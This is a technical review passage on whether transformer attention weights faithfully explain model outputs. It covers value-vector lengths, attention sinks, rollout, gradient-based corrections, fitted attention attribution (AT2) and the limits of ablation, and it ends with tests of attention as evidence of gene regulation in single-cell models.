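Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed how a head can put most of its weight on a token and take very little from it. After averaging the value vectors, a head multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. Multiplying each value vector by this matrix before averaging gives the same result. If f(x_j) is the transformed value vector of position j, the head's output is

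y_i = Σ_j a_ij f(x_j)

Position j therefore contributes a vector whose length is its attention weight times the length of f(x_j). If the separator has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.4, more than four times as long.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences. In one head of layer 2, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The table shows the rank correlation between weight and length, which is −1 when a larger weight always goes with a shorter vector.

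| Tokens | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

The separator's short vector f(x_j) largely offsets its large weight, so its contribution was generally small. This supports the no-op interpretation. The short vector also explains the small gradients, because the head's output changes at the rate f(x_j) when a_ij alone changes. For ordinary words, weight and vector length are almost unrelated, so a heatmap of the weights leaves out a factor that readers cannot infer from it.

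That factor depends partly on how common a word is. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank, while the attention weights showed almost no relation to frequency (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested both measures on a task with reference answers, matching each word of an English translation to its German source word. For each English word, they chose the source word with the largest weight, or with the largest weight times length. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with weight times length. A dedicated word-matching program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%. The result suggests that the lengths carry useful information, though it doesn't directly test faithfulness because the reference answers come from people.

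Two heads can add vectors from the same token that cancel out, which the vectors' lengths alone don't show. For a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add up a token's contributions from all heads and then take the length of the sum. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, notes that most of the heads that matter for performance remain hard to interpret even when lengths are included.

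### Attention sinks

Language models that generate text from left to right often put large weights on the first token, which is usually a marker for the beginning of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the work of Xiao and colleagues, who called this an attention sink. They found that deleting the first few tokens from a model's memory makes it break down when it processes a long stream of text.

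The usual explanation is that softmax makes the weights sum to 1 even when no position holds information useful to the head. The unneeded weight then changes the head's output least if it falls on a token with a short value vector. In a left-to-right model, every later position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes the first token a natural anchor. BERT has no such ordering, but its separators appear in every input. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, also reports attention sinks in models that process images.

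The weight on a sink does carry information, though about the head more than the token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this by treating the sink's value vector as zero. The output of the head is then

output_i ≈ (1 − a_i,sink) × average of the other value vectors

where the average uses the other weights, rescaled to sum to 1. A weight of 0.9 on the sink turns the head down to a tenth of its full strength.

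*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two heads that earlier studies found to switch off in this way. One, in Google's Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. The other, in Meta's Llama 2 7B, is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

Ran-Milo also proved that softmax attention needs a sink for a simplified version of this behaviour. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer model that does this almost perfectly needs the value vectors of ordinary tokens to compute the average at the trigger, so those vectors can't be close to zero. If the model put substantial weight on these tokens where the output should be zero, its output would be wrong. The weight must therefore go to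 the first token, which has no content.

For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that the task can be solved without a sink by replacing softmax attention with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports design changes that suppress sinks without making a language model worse at predicting text, so the proof doesn't show that good language models need sinks. The paper traces sinks mainly to the size of the attention heads and the lengths of the training texts, and finds that sinks make some heads attend more to nearby words.

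Another approach is to give each head a separate way to turn off its output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current hidden state. The first token's average share of the attention weight fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The gated models also predicted text slightly better.

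A heatmap from such a model probably looks more sensible, but it doesn't show the gate. A head whose gate is nearly closed can put large weights on meaningful words and still contribute almost nothing.

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models instead give each head's softmax an extra learned score that belongs to no token, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in a trial of this method, the extra score absorbed most of the sink's weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the method out of its final design.

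*BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites an analysis according to which the sink holds information about the whole input and influences the output. We therefore can't assume that a sink is empty without measuring its value vector.

### Following attention through the layers

Vector lengths show how much each position contributes within a layer. But in later layers each position holds a mixture of tokens, so the lengths don't show which words the contribution came from. Attention rollout, the method behind Abnar and Zuidema's half-and-half estimate of mixing, traces the attention weights back through the layers to the input.

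Let V_l be the table of hidden states at layer l, with one row per position, and W the table of attention weights, averaged over heads. If one ignores the MLP and the matrices that transform the hidden states, a layer computes

V_(l+1) = V_l + W V_l = (W + I) V_l

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual connection, the step that keeps the old hidden state and adds to it. Each row of W sums to 1 and so does each row of I, so one divides by 2 to get shares that sum to 1:

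A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers, so the result for two layers is A_2 A_1. The example below uses invented weights for the two-token input "not good". Each cell lists the share of "not", then the share of "good".

| Position | W, layer 1 | A, layer 1 | W, layer 2 | A, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| good | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.95 |

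To find how much of the final hidden state at "good" comes from the word "not", we add up two paths. The path through the position of "not" after the first layer contributes 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the path through the position of "good" contributes 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The total is 0.33, although the raw weight in the second layer is only 0.1. Without the identity term, the total would be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62, which is too high because it leaves out the part of the hidden state that the position of "good" carries over from itself.

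Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they compared the word rankings from raw attention and rollout with the ranking from blank-out. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. However, raw attention already reached 0.69 in the first layer, where positions still correspond to words. They also compared the rankings with gradients on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews. Neither method was of much use there, with last-layer correlations of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

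Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could flow from each input word to the output. It did about as well as rollout or slightly better, but it takes much longer to compute.

Because rollout ignores the value vectors, it would still give 0.33 if the vector passing from "not" to "good" were a tenth as long. Averaging also treats all heads alike, whereas *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns how to use the different heads. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but cautions that its "information flow" doesn't exactly match how the hidden states evolve.

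Sinks make these omissions worse in left-to-right models. The first token attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Suppose every later position puts half its weight on the first token in every layer. After accounting for the residual connection, a quarter of each position's share goes to the first token in each layer, leaving only 0.75^10, or about 6%, for all other tokens after ten layers. Rollout would attribute the other 94% of the hidden state to a token that may have contributed almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout favours early tokens in such models and needs a correction for how many positions can attend to each token, but that correction would not account for a sink's short value vector.

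*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) presents a method that tracks contributions directly, adding them up over all paths from an input token to the score of a possible next word. These contributions can be negative, which rollout cannot show because all its numbers are positive. One test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary", and the second "John" helps the model rule out "John". In Pythia, a family of open language models, the second "John" got less credit for predicting "John" than the first at all five sizes tested, and its credit was negative at three of them.

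### Inputs that push against the prediction

Some attention heads regularly have this negative effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. When the model is about to predict a word that has already appeared, these heads attend to the earlier occurrence and lower the word's score. A heatmap would correctly mark that occurrence as important, but a reader would probably assume that it made the word more likely. Ablation can also miss the effect, because the second head often compensates when the first is removed.

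Attention weights can also be nearly the same when the outputs differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a model that had been told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, its average attention weight on the word in the instruction was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed.

The sign of a contribution depends on the direction of its vector. Let g be the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the head's output, that is, the direction in which the score rises fastest. For small changes, position j then adds about

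a_ij (g · f(x_j))

to the score. Take the earlier word with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 4, and suppose that the vector is (−3.2, 2.4) and g is (1, 0). The length of the contribution is 0.4, but its effect on the score is 0.1 × (−3.2) = −0.32. One gets the same number by multiplying the attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight. "Attention times gradient", a common way to improve a heatmap, therefore takes account of both the length and the direction of the value vector.

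Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for wrong signs. For each example, they take the input with the largest explanation score, ignoring its sign, remove it, and compute

ΔC = confidence before removal − confidence after removal

where confidence is the probability of the answer the model originally gave. If the score is positive, ΔC should be positive too. Suppose a model calls a review negative with a probability of 0.90, and the heatmap highlights "good". If removing "good" raises the probability to 0.94, ΔC is −0.04 and the heatmap fails on this example. The violation ratio is the share of examples that fail.

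Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets. They removed inputs in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention weights to zero, or replacing them with a blank) and averaged the results. Their text classifiers used recurrent or convolutional networks. The only transformers they tested were VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images, so the transformer results below don't come from text-only models.

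### Which correction repairs which fault

The table shows the results for these two transformers. The middle columns show whether each method accounts for vector length, earlier layers and sign. The last column gives the average fall in confidence after removing the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of inputs. A good explanation has a low violation ratio and a large fall in confidence.

| Explanation | Length | Layers | Sign | Violation ratio | Fall in confidence |
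|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | – | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight | no | no | no | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Weight × vector length | yes | no | no | 0.423 | 0.146 |
| Rollout | no | yes | no | 0.434 | 0.073 |
| Weight × gradient, last layer | yes | no | yes | 0.287 | 0.127 |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers | yes | yes | yes | 0.265 | 0.194 |
| Weight × gradient, all layers | yes | yes | yes | 0.212 | 0.318 |

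The relevance method comes from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). It passes the score of one possible answer back through the network in proportion to each part's contribution, dropping negative contributions. Unlike rollout, it can therefore produce a different heatmap for each possible answer.

Raw attention was hardly better than a random explanation at getting signs right. Including vector length helped only slightly, as expected, since a length is never negative. Using the gradient in the last layer reduced sign violations considerably but did not improve the fall in confidence, so it was no better than raw attention at finding the inputs that mattered. Only the methods that combined gradients with all layers did much better than raw attention on both measures. Rollout traces the layers without gradients, and the inputs it ranked highest mattered less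 than those with the highest raw weights.

A violation doesn't always mean that an input pushed against the answer. The test ignores the size of ΔC, and removing an input that hardly matters may raise or lower the confidence almost by chance. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that this happens often. They multiplied the weights by either the sign of the gradient alone or its size alone, and averaged the results across models without separating out the transformers.

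| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The size alone helps at least as much as the sign, which Liu and colleagues emphasise. Because the size leaves every score positive, it can only help by changing which input scores highest. Many of the original violations therefore came from picking the wrong input, and the rest of the improvement came from getting its sign right.

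Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest later test in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. They divided an image's pixels into equal groups by explanation score and blanked out one group at a time. For every pair of groups, they checked whether blanking out the higher-scoring group reduced the classifier's confidence more, and they gave mistakes more weight when the two scores were further apart. On three image classifiers and three datasets, they too found that using gradients and combining layers made attention-based explanations markedly more faithful.

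The best method in one test may not be the best for another model. Weight × gradient over all layers was the most successful method in Liu and colleagues' test, but *SkipPLUS* (2024) reports that it did worse than Grad-CAM, an older gradient-based method, on a large image model called EVA.

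## Language models: tracing an answer to the passages it used

When a language model answers a question about a document, a reader may want to know which passages the answer came from. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses ablation as the standard, meaning that a passage influenced an answer if removing it makes that same answer less likely. By this standard, a passage that misled the model counts as an influence, but a passage that supports the answer doesn't count if the model would have answered the same way without it.

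Each ablation requires another run of the model, and every new answer needs its own ablations. Attention weights take almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. The paper therefore tests whether these weights can predict the ablation results.

It evaluates passage scores with two metrics. The top-5 drop is how much the answer's log-probability falls when the five highest-scoring passages are removed. A drop of 1 means the probability falls to about 37% of its original value. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates the scores of all the passages. To compute it, one removes many random sets of passages, sums the scores of the remaining passages each time, and takes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. An LDS of 1 means the sums and the probabilities rank the removals in the same order.

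### Fitting a coefficient to each head

One of the paper's examples uses a report on an American football game. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answers a question about a kicker by listing field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. As it writes the answer, one attention head in layer 19 puts large attention weights on those three numbers in the report. A head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 put theirs on unrelated words.

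The paper's method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. For head h and passage s, it adds up the attention weights on the passage's tokens and averages the result over the tokens of the answer. Call this A_h(s). The passage's score is then

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h A_h(s)

where θ_h is a coefficient that AT2 learns once for each head and uses for every passage and every answer. The table shows the calculation for two heads with invented weights and the coefficients θ = (10, 1).

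| Passage | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 2.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.60 |

The plain average ranks passage B first because head 2 has the larger attention weights. AT2 gives more weight to head 1, which was the better indicator in training of which passages the model used, so it ranks passage A first.

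The coefficients come from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, AT2 runs the model 32 times, each time blocking attention to a random half or so of the context, and records the probability p of the original answer. It then adjusts θ to minimise

loss(θ) = − average over examples of corr(Σ_kept score(s), log(p / (1 − p)))

The sum is over the passages that remain in one ablation, and the correlation is over the 32 ablations of an example. A linear prediction suits the log-odds of p better than p itself. All coefficients start out equal, so AT2 begins as a plain average and departs from it only where the ablations support a different weighting.

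Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run, even when the software doesn't store attention weights and AT2 has to recompute them. Fitting a separate linear model to ablations of each answer needs at least 32 runs per answer to do about as well. By that count, AT2 takes less computation overall, including training, after roughly 2,000 answers.

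The paper tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three question-answering datasets. It also tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and traced the final answers back to sentences in that reasoning. AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as the separate linear models, which used up to 256 ablations of the answer they were explaining. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Llama and Phi also answered questions better when given only the passages that AT2 ranked highest.

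Adding up scores misrepresents passages that repeat each other, though. Suppose two passages both state the answer, so either can replace the other, like the two words in "dull, dreary". Leave-one-out removes only one passage at a time, so it misses that they matter. AT2's random ablations often remove both, and a linear fit to these ablations gives each passage half the credit. But the sum still implies that the second passage adds as much as the first, when it adds nothing once the first is present.

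According to the paper, attention weights have another limit. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both words but writes only one. Its attention weights don't show which evidence supports which word.

### Why a plain average works for some models only

Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that averaging the attention weights over all heads was nearly as good as ablation for some models and very inaccurate for others, including Phi-3.5-mini. In the football example, averaged attention gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

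The learned coefficients may explain why, though the paper doesn't test this. The large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers in Phi but spread more evenly across layers in Llama. If only Phi's middle layers are informative, averaging over all layers mixes their weights with a lot of noise. Averaging does less harm in a model with useful heads at every depth.

Fitting can also correct for what attention weights leave out. A head with short value vectors can get a small coefficient, and a head that usually lowers the score of what it attends to can get a negative one. But a head's coefficient is the same for every passage, so it can't correct for a token whose value vector is unusual within that head, such as an attention sink.

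### Image regions and long reasoning

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the method to models that reason at length about an image. They wanted to show users, while the model is still writing, which parts of the image each reasoning step depends on. They grouped the image into 16 to 128 regions that roughly match objects or blocks of text. Then, as in AT2, they fit one coefficient per head to 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. To ablate a region, they set all attention scores for it to minus infinity.

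Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were tested on mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions. The table gives the range of the four models' averages.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.01 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.84 | 2.5–3.1 |
| AttnLRP (relevance passed back through the layers) | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 2.3–2.8 |
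| TAM (based on internal activations) | 0.67–0.69 | 0.95–0.99 | 1.7–2.1 |
| Fitted attention | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

Random scores reach an LDS of 0.3, though one would expect about 0. This is probably because the random scores are all positive, so their sum grows with the number of image regions that remain, as does the probability of the answer. If so, the LDS of averaged attention is only about 0.1 higher than one would get from the number of remaining regions alone.

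The fitted scores come close to what any additive score could achieve here. Kang and colleagues compared them with scores obtained by ablating each region and measuring the effect. The LDS was 0.70 for the fitted scores and 0.72 for the ablation scores, which took about 71 times as long to compute. For single regions, the predicted effects matched the measured ones with an R² of 0.65. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network that had 256 times as many parameters raised the R² only to 0.67.

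The coefficients transferred less well between tasks than they did in AT2. For Qwen3-VL, coefficients fitted to one kind of task scored 0.70 to 0.74 on that task but 0.53 to 0.65 on the others, so Kang and colleagues trained on a mixture of tasks. A more serious problem is that they fitted the coefficients only to examples the model had answered correctly. When the reasoning led to a wrong answer, the predictions became less accurate about a fifth of the way through. These are the cases where a user would most want to know what the model was using.

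### Influence that passes through generated text

A passage's influence is harder to trace in a long answer, because the model also reads its own earlier sentences. A passage may shape the first step of a calculation and affect the conclusion only through that step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces this indirect influence with a graph that has an arrow from every sentence to each generated sentence after it.

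The strengths of the arrows come from any existing attribution method. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest, so that the arrows into each generated sentence sum to 1. Suppose the first generated sentence draws 0.9 on passage A and 0.1 on passage B. The conclusion draws 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.6 on the first generated sentence. Judged by direct influence alone, B matters three times as much as A. With the indirect path, the total for A is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and the total for B is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. If the matrix A holds the strengths of all the arrows, the totals over paths of every length are

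A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

This resembles attention rollout, except that the steps are generated sentences instead of layers.

Walker and Ewetz applied the graph to five attribution methods and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted prompt sentences in order of their attribution scores and measured how quickly the answer became improbable. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B on two datasets, and all four models on arithmetic problems. The graph improved the result in all 80 comparisons, by an average of 11% on the two datasets and 16% on the arithmetic problems.

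They also checked how evenly the scores covered the sentences needed to solve each arithmetic problem. Coverage improved in 17 of 20 comparisons, but this test assumes the model used every sentence a person would need, so it partly measures plausibility.

Only one method used attention, and it multiplied the weights by a form of gradient. On questions that require several steps, the graph reduced the area under Llama 3 8B's deletion curve for this method from 0.470 to 0.418 (lower is better). For a method that removes one sentence at a time, the graph reduced it from 0.341 to 0.307. The attention-based scores were therefore still worse with the graph than the sentence-removal scores were without it. Walker and Ewetz did not try AT2's scores, although the graph could use them. They also drop negative scores, so their graph can't show that a passage made the answer less likely.

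### Does ablation create unnatural inputs?

All these results rely on ablation, and a text with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The answer's probability might then fall because the input is strange rather than because the answer depended on the missing piece. This objection is strongest for single-word deletions, since removing a whole sentence usually leaves readable text.

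Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, address it by comparing each explanation with random selections of the same size. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, remove the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty input) / (original score − score with empty input)

In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain and 0.50 for an empty input, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They repeat this with 50 random selections. The win rate is the share of these selections that the explanation beats, and a win rate of 50% is no better than chance.

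This comparison matters because removing almost anything harms a prediction. In 53 of 120 tests on written reasoning, a standard score without a random baseline led to a different verdict from ICE. In 49 of those 53, the verdict was favourable under the standard score but not under ICE.

For single tokens, Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using attention weights averaged over all layers and heads. For four of the models, the table lists the win rates in percent of attention and then gradients when the other tokens are deleted. SST-2 is the SST film-review task, and e-SNLI is a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each label.

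| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |

Across all seven models, attention did better than gradients in 25 of 28 cases, the reverse of the usual result for older recurrent classifiers. Gradients are therefore not a safe reference in general. They often favoured function words at the start of a sentence, and they account for 14 of the 18 win rates below 50%, while attention accounts for the other 4. But attention's results range from worse than random to excellent, even for a single model, which is consistent with the mixed record of averaged attention on passages.

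Basu and Chakraborty then replaced the unwanted tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them, which keeps the input at its normal length. For Qwen on e-SNLI, attention's win rate hardly changed (77.3% and 77.5%). For Llama 3.2 on the same dataset, it fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient's stayed at about 83%. On the long IMDB reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates than deletion. In 5 of the 28 cases for attention, the win rate reached 55%, the minimum they count as evidence of faithfulness, with only one of the two methods. These differences partly support the objection to ablation, and a result that holds under both methods is considerably stronger evidence than one that holds under only one.

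They also measured how well each explanation agreed with the words that people had marked in e-SNLI. For all three models, the correlation between this agreement and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14, but a strong one is unlikely. This is direct evidence for Jacovi and Goldberg's view that human judgement can't replace a test of faithfulness.

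Another confounding factor is how much of the input an ablation leaves intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input, to zero. A method with generally high scores therefore keeps more words. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 17 for attention, and got the better result for preserving the prediction (0.132 against 0.052).

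Huang and Chan fix this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 have a mean of 0.37. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which have a mean of 0.53 and the same order.

After this correction, attention from the last layer was better than random at choosing words that preserve the prediction, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 over five datasets for one model and 0.461 against 0.365 for the other. It was no better than random at choosing words whose removal changes the prediction (0.768 against 0.779, and 0.507 against 0.499). Most methods, including those based on gradients, beat random scores only when more than half the words remained.

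The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still be unlike real text. AT2 avoids zeroed embeddings by blocking attention to a passage while leaving its tokens in place. However, it learns its coefficients only from this kind of ablation, so its results don't show whether they would also predict the effect of replacing one passage with another.

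### Moving attention weight on purpose

If attention weights drive a model's behaviour, changing the weights should change the behaviour. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, using articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers believe help a model carry information forward. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head before the softmax.

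At the strongest setting, the average weight on such tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24% of its original value. In OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, for example, it rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. This increase is surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4, so the weight should have risen several-fold unless these tokens already held most of the attention.

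The models did not get reliably better at using earlier text. Dangal and Shakya found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5 points, but they ran that test with only two random seeds. Their check that the weights had moved covered only a distance of five tokens, whereas many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

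They conclude that average attention mostly reflects a model's processing and does not control it, but their comparison of two models supports this less well than they suggest. Over 80 tokens, average attention fell more steeply in Llama 3.2 1B than in OPT-1.3B, and Llama also picked out the right fact less often (58.5% against 84.0%). This is what one would expect if attention mattered, though they present it as the opposite of what the attention curves predict. The intervention is better evidence, but it shows only that giving function words more weight in all heads alike doesn't help. It provides little evidence about the few heads that read a relevant passage.

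### Does the fitted score vindicate attention?

In Kang and colleagues' results, averaged attention and fitted attention use the same weights and differ mainly in the coefficients, yet the LDS rises from about 0.40 with averaging to 0.70 with fitting. The weights must contain the information, since a linear formula can extract it. But a heatmap would not reveal it, because the coefficients needed come from tens of thousands of ablations. AT2 is best understood as a fast estimate of ablation results. It does not answer Jain and Wallace's objection to raw weights, and any fault in the ablations used to fit it also affects its estimates.

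A large coefficient also does not prove that a head passes on information from the passages it attends to. AT2 would rely just as much on a head that attends to the right passage but contributes almost nothing, as long as other heads use that passage at the same time. Finding out which heads carry the information would require ablating the heads themselves.

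## Gene and protein models: reading biology from attention

People often interpret attention in models trained on biological data as showing how the organism works. If a model puts a high weight on one gene while updating another, they conclude that one regulates the other. This is a claim about cells, so testing it requires measurements from cells. It is also separate from faithfulness, since a head could match real biology but hardly affect the model's output, or it could drive the output while tracking only which genes are active together.

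### The claim about gene regulation

Cells express (use) their genes to different degrees. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the expression of other genes. Biologists call the full set of these relations a gene regulatory network.

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene expression in about 30 million and 33 million single cells, respectively. Both use genes as tokens. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by expression, while scGPT receives each gene with its expression level. Their training data doesn't label which gene regulates which, but according to *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the papers that introduced the models presented reading regulatory networks from attention as a key application. The review *Advancing bioinformatics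 with language models* also describes both models as using attention to infer regulation.

Kendiukhov scored each pair of genes by averaging the attention weight between them over all heads in a layer and over many cells. The test data came from more than 640,000 K562 cells, a human leukaemia line, in which researchers reduced the expression of one gene at a time (a knockdown) and recorded which other genes responded. If attention reflects regulation, the genes that respond to a knockdown should have high scores with the knocked-down gene. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen responding gene scores higher than a randomly chosen non-responding one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

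### A baseline that ignores the knocked-down gene

Kendiukhov compared attention with the correlation between two genes' expression levels, and with three properties of the responding gene alone: its variance, its mean expression, and the share of cells in which the experiment failed to detect it. The table also includes a later test on retinal RPE1 cells.

| Predictor | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
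| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the gene alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to them | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Change when correlation is added to them | −0.002 | −0.0006 |

In K562 cells, attention did no better than a correlation computed from 2,000 untreated cells. Variance did much better than either, even though a gene's variance doesn't depend on which other gene is knocked down and so can't show which gene regulates which. Variance works because some genes change detectably after many different knockdowns. If gene A responds to 60 of 280 knockdowns and gene B to 2, a ranking that always puts A above B will usually be right.

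A score for a pair of genes therefore has to add something to what the single genes already predict. To test whether attention does, Kendiukhov fitted logistic regressions to 559,720 combinations of a knockdown and a possible responding gene, and tested them on knockdowns left out of the fit. Attention added nothing, even when each responding gene was compared only with non-responding genes of similar mean, variance and detection rate. More flexible models and harder ways of splitting the data made little difference.

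The RPE1 result is the best evidence in attention's favour. Over 1,251 knockdowns, attention beat correlation at every layer. But among matched genes the two scored almost the same, at 0.568 and 0.561, so most of attention's lead probably came from tracking gene-level properties more closely. The lead also didn't hold in an experiment on K562 cells that activated genes instead of suppressing them, where attention scored 0.55 and correlation scored 0.65.

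The success of variance also shows that knockdown responses are a poor test of direct regulation. A regulator's real target may barely change because other genes compensate, and a gene it doesn't regulate directly may change strongly through intermediates. The July revision of *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) therefore limits the negative conclusion to predicting knockdown responses. It adds a test on nine transcription factors with enough known targets in TRRUST, a database of published regulatory pairs. Attention in layer 13 of Geneformer ranked their targets above other genes with a mean AUROC of 0.654, and did better than chance for all nine. In RPE1 cells, however, the mean over 54 transcription factors was only 0.559.

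The July version also tests whether the method can detect regulation at all. In simulated cells with a known network, adding pairwise scores to gene-level properties raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. But Kendiukhov had rescaled the simulated genes so that variance carried no information about the targets. The test therefore shows that the method can detect regulation, but not that it would find a weak signal in real cells, where variance is a strong predictor.

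### Removing the "regulatory" heads

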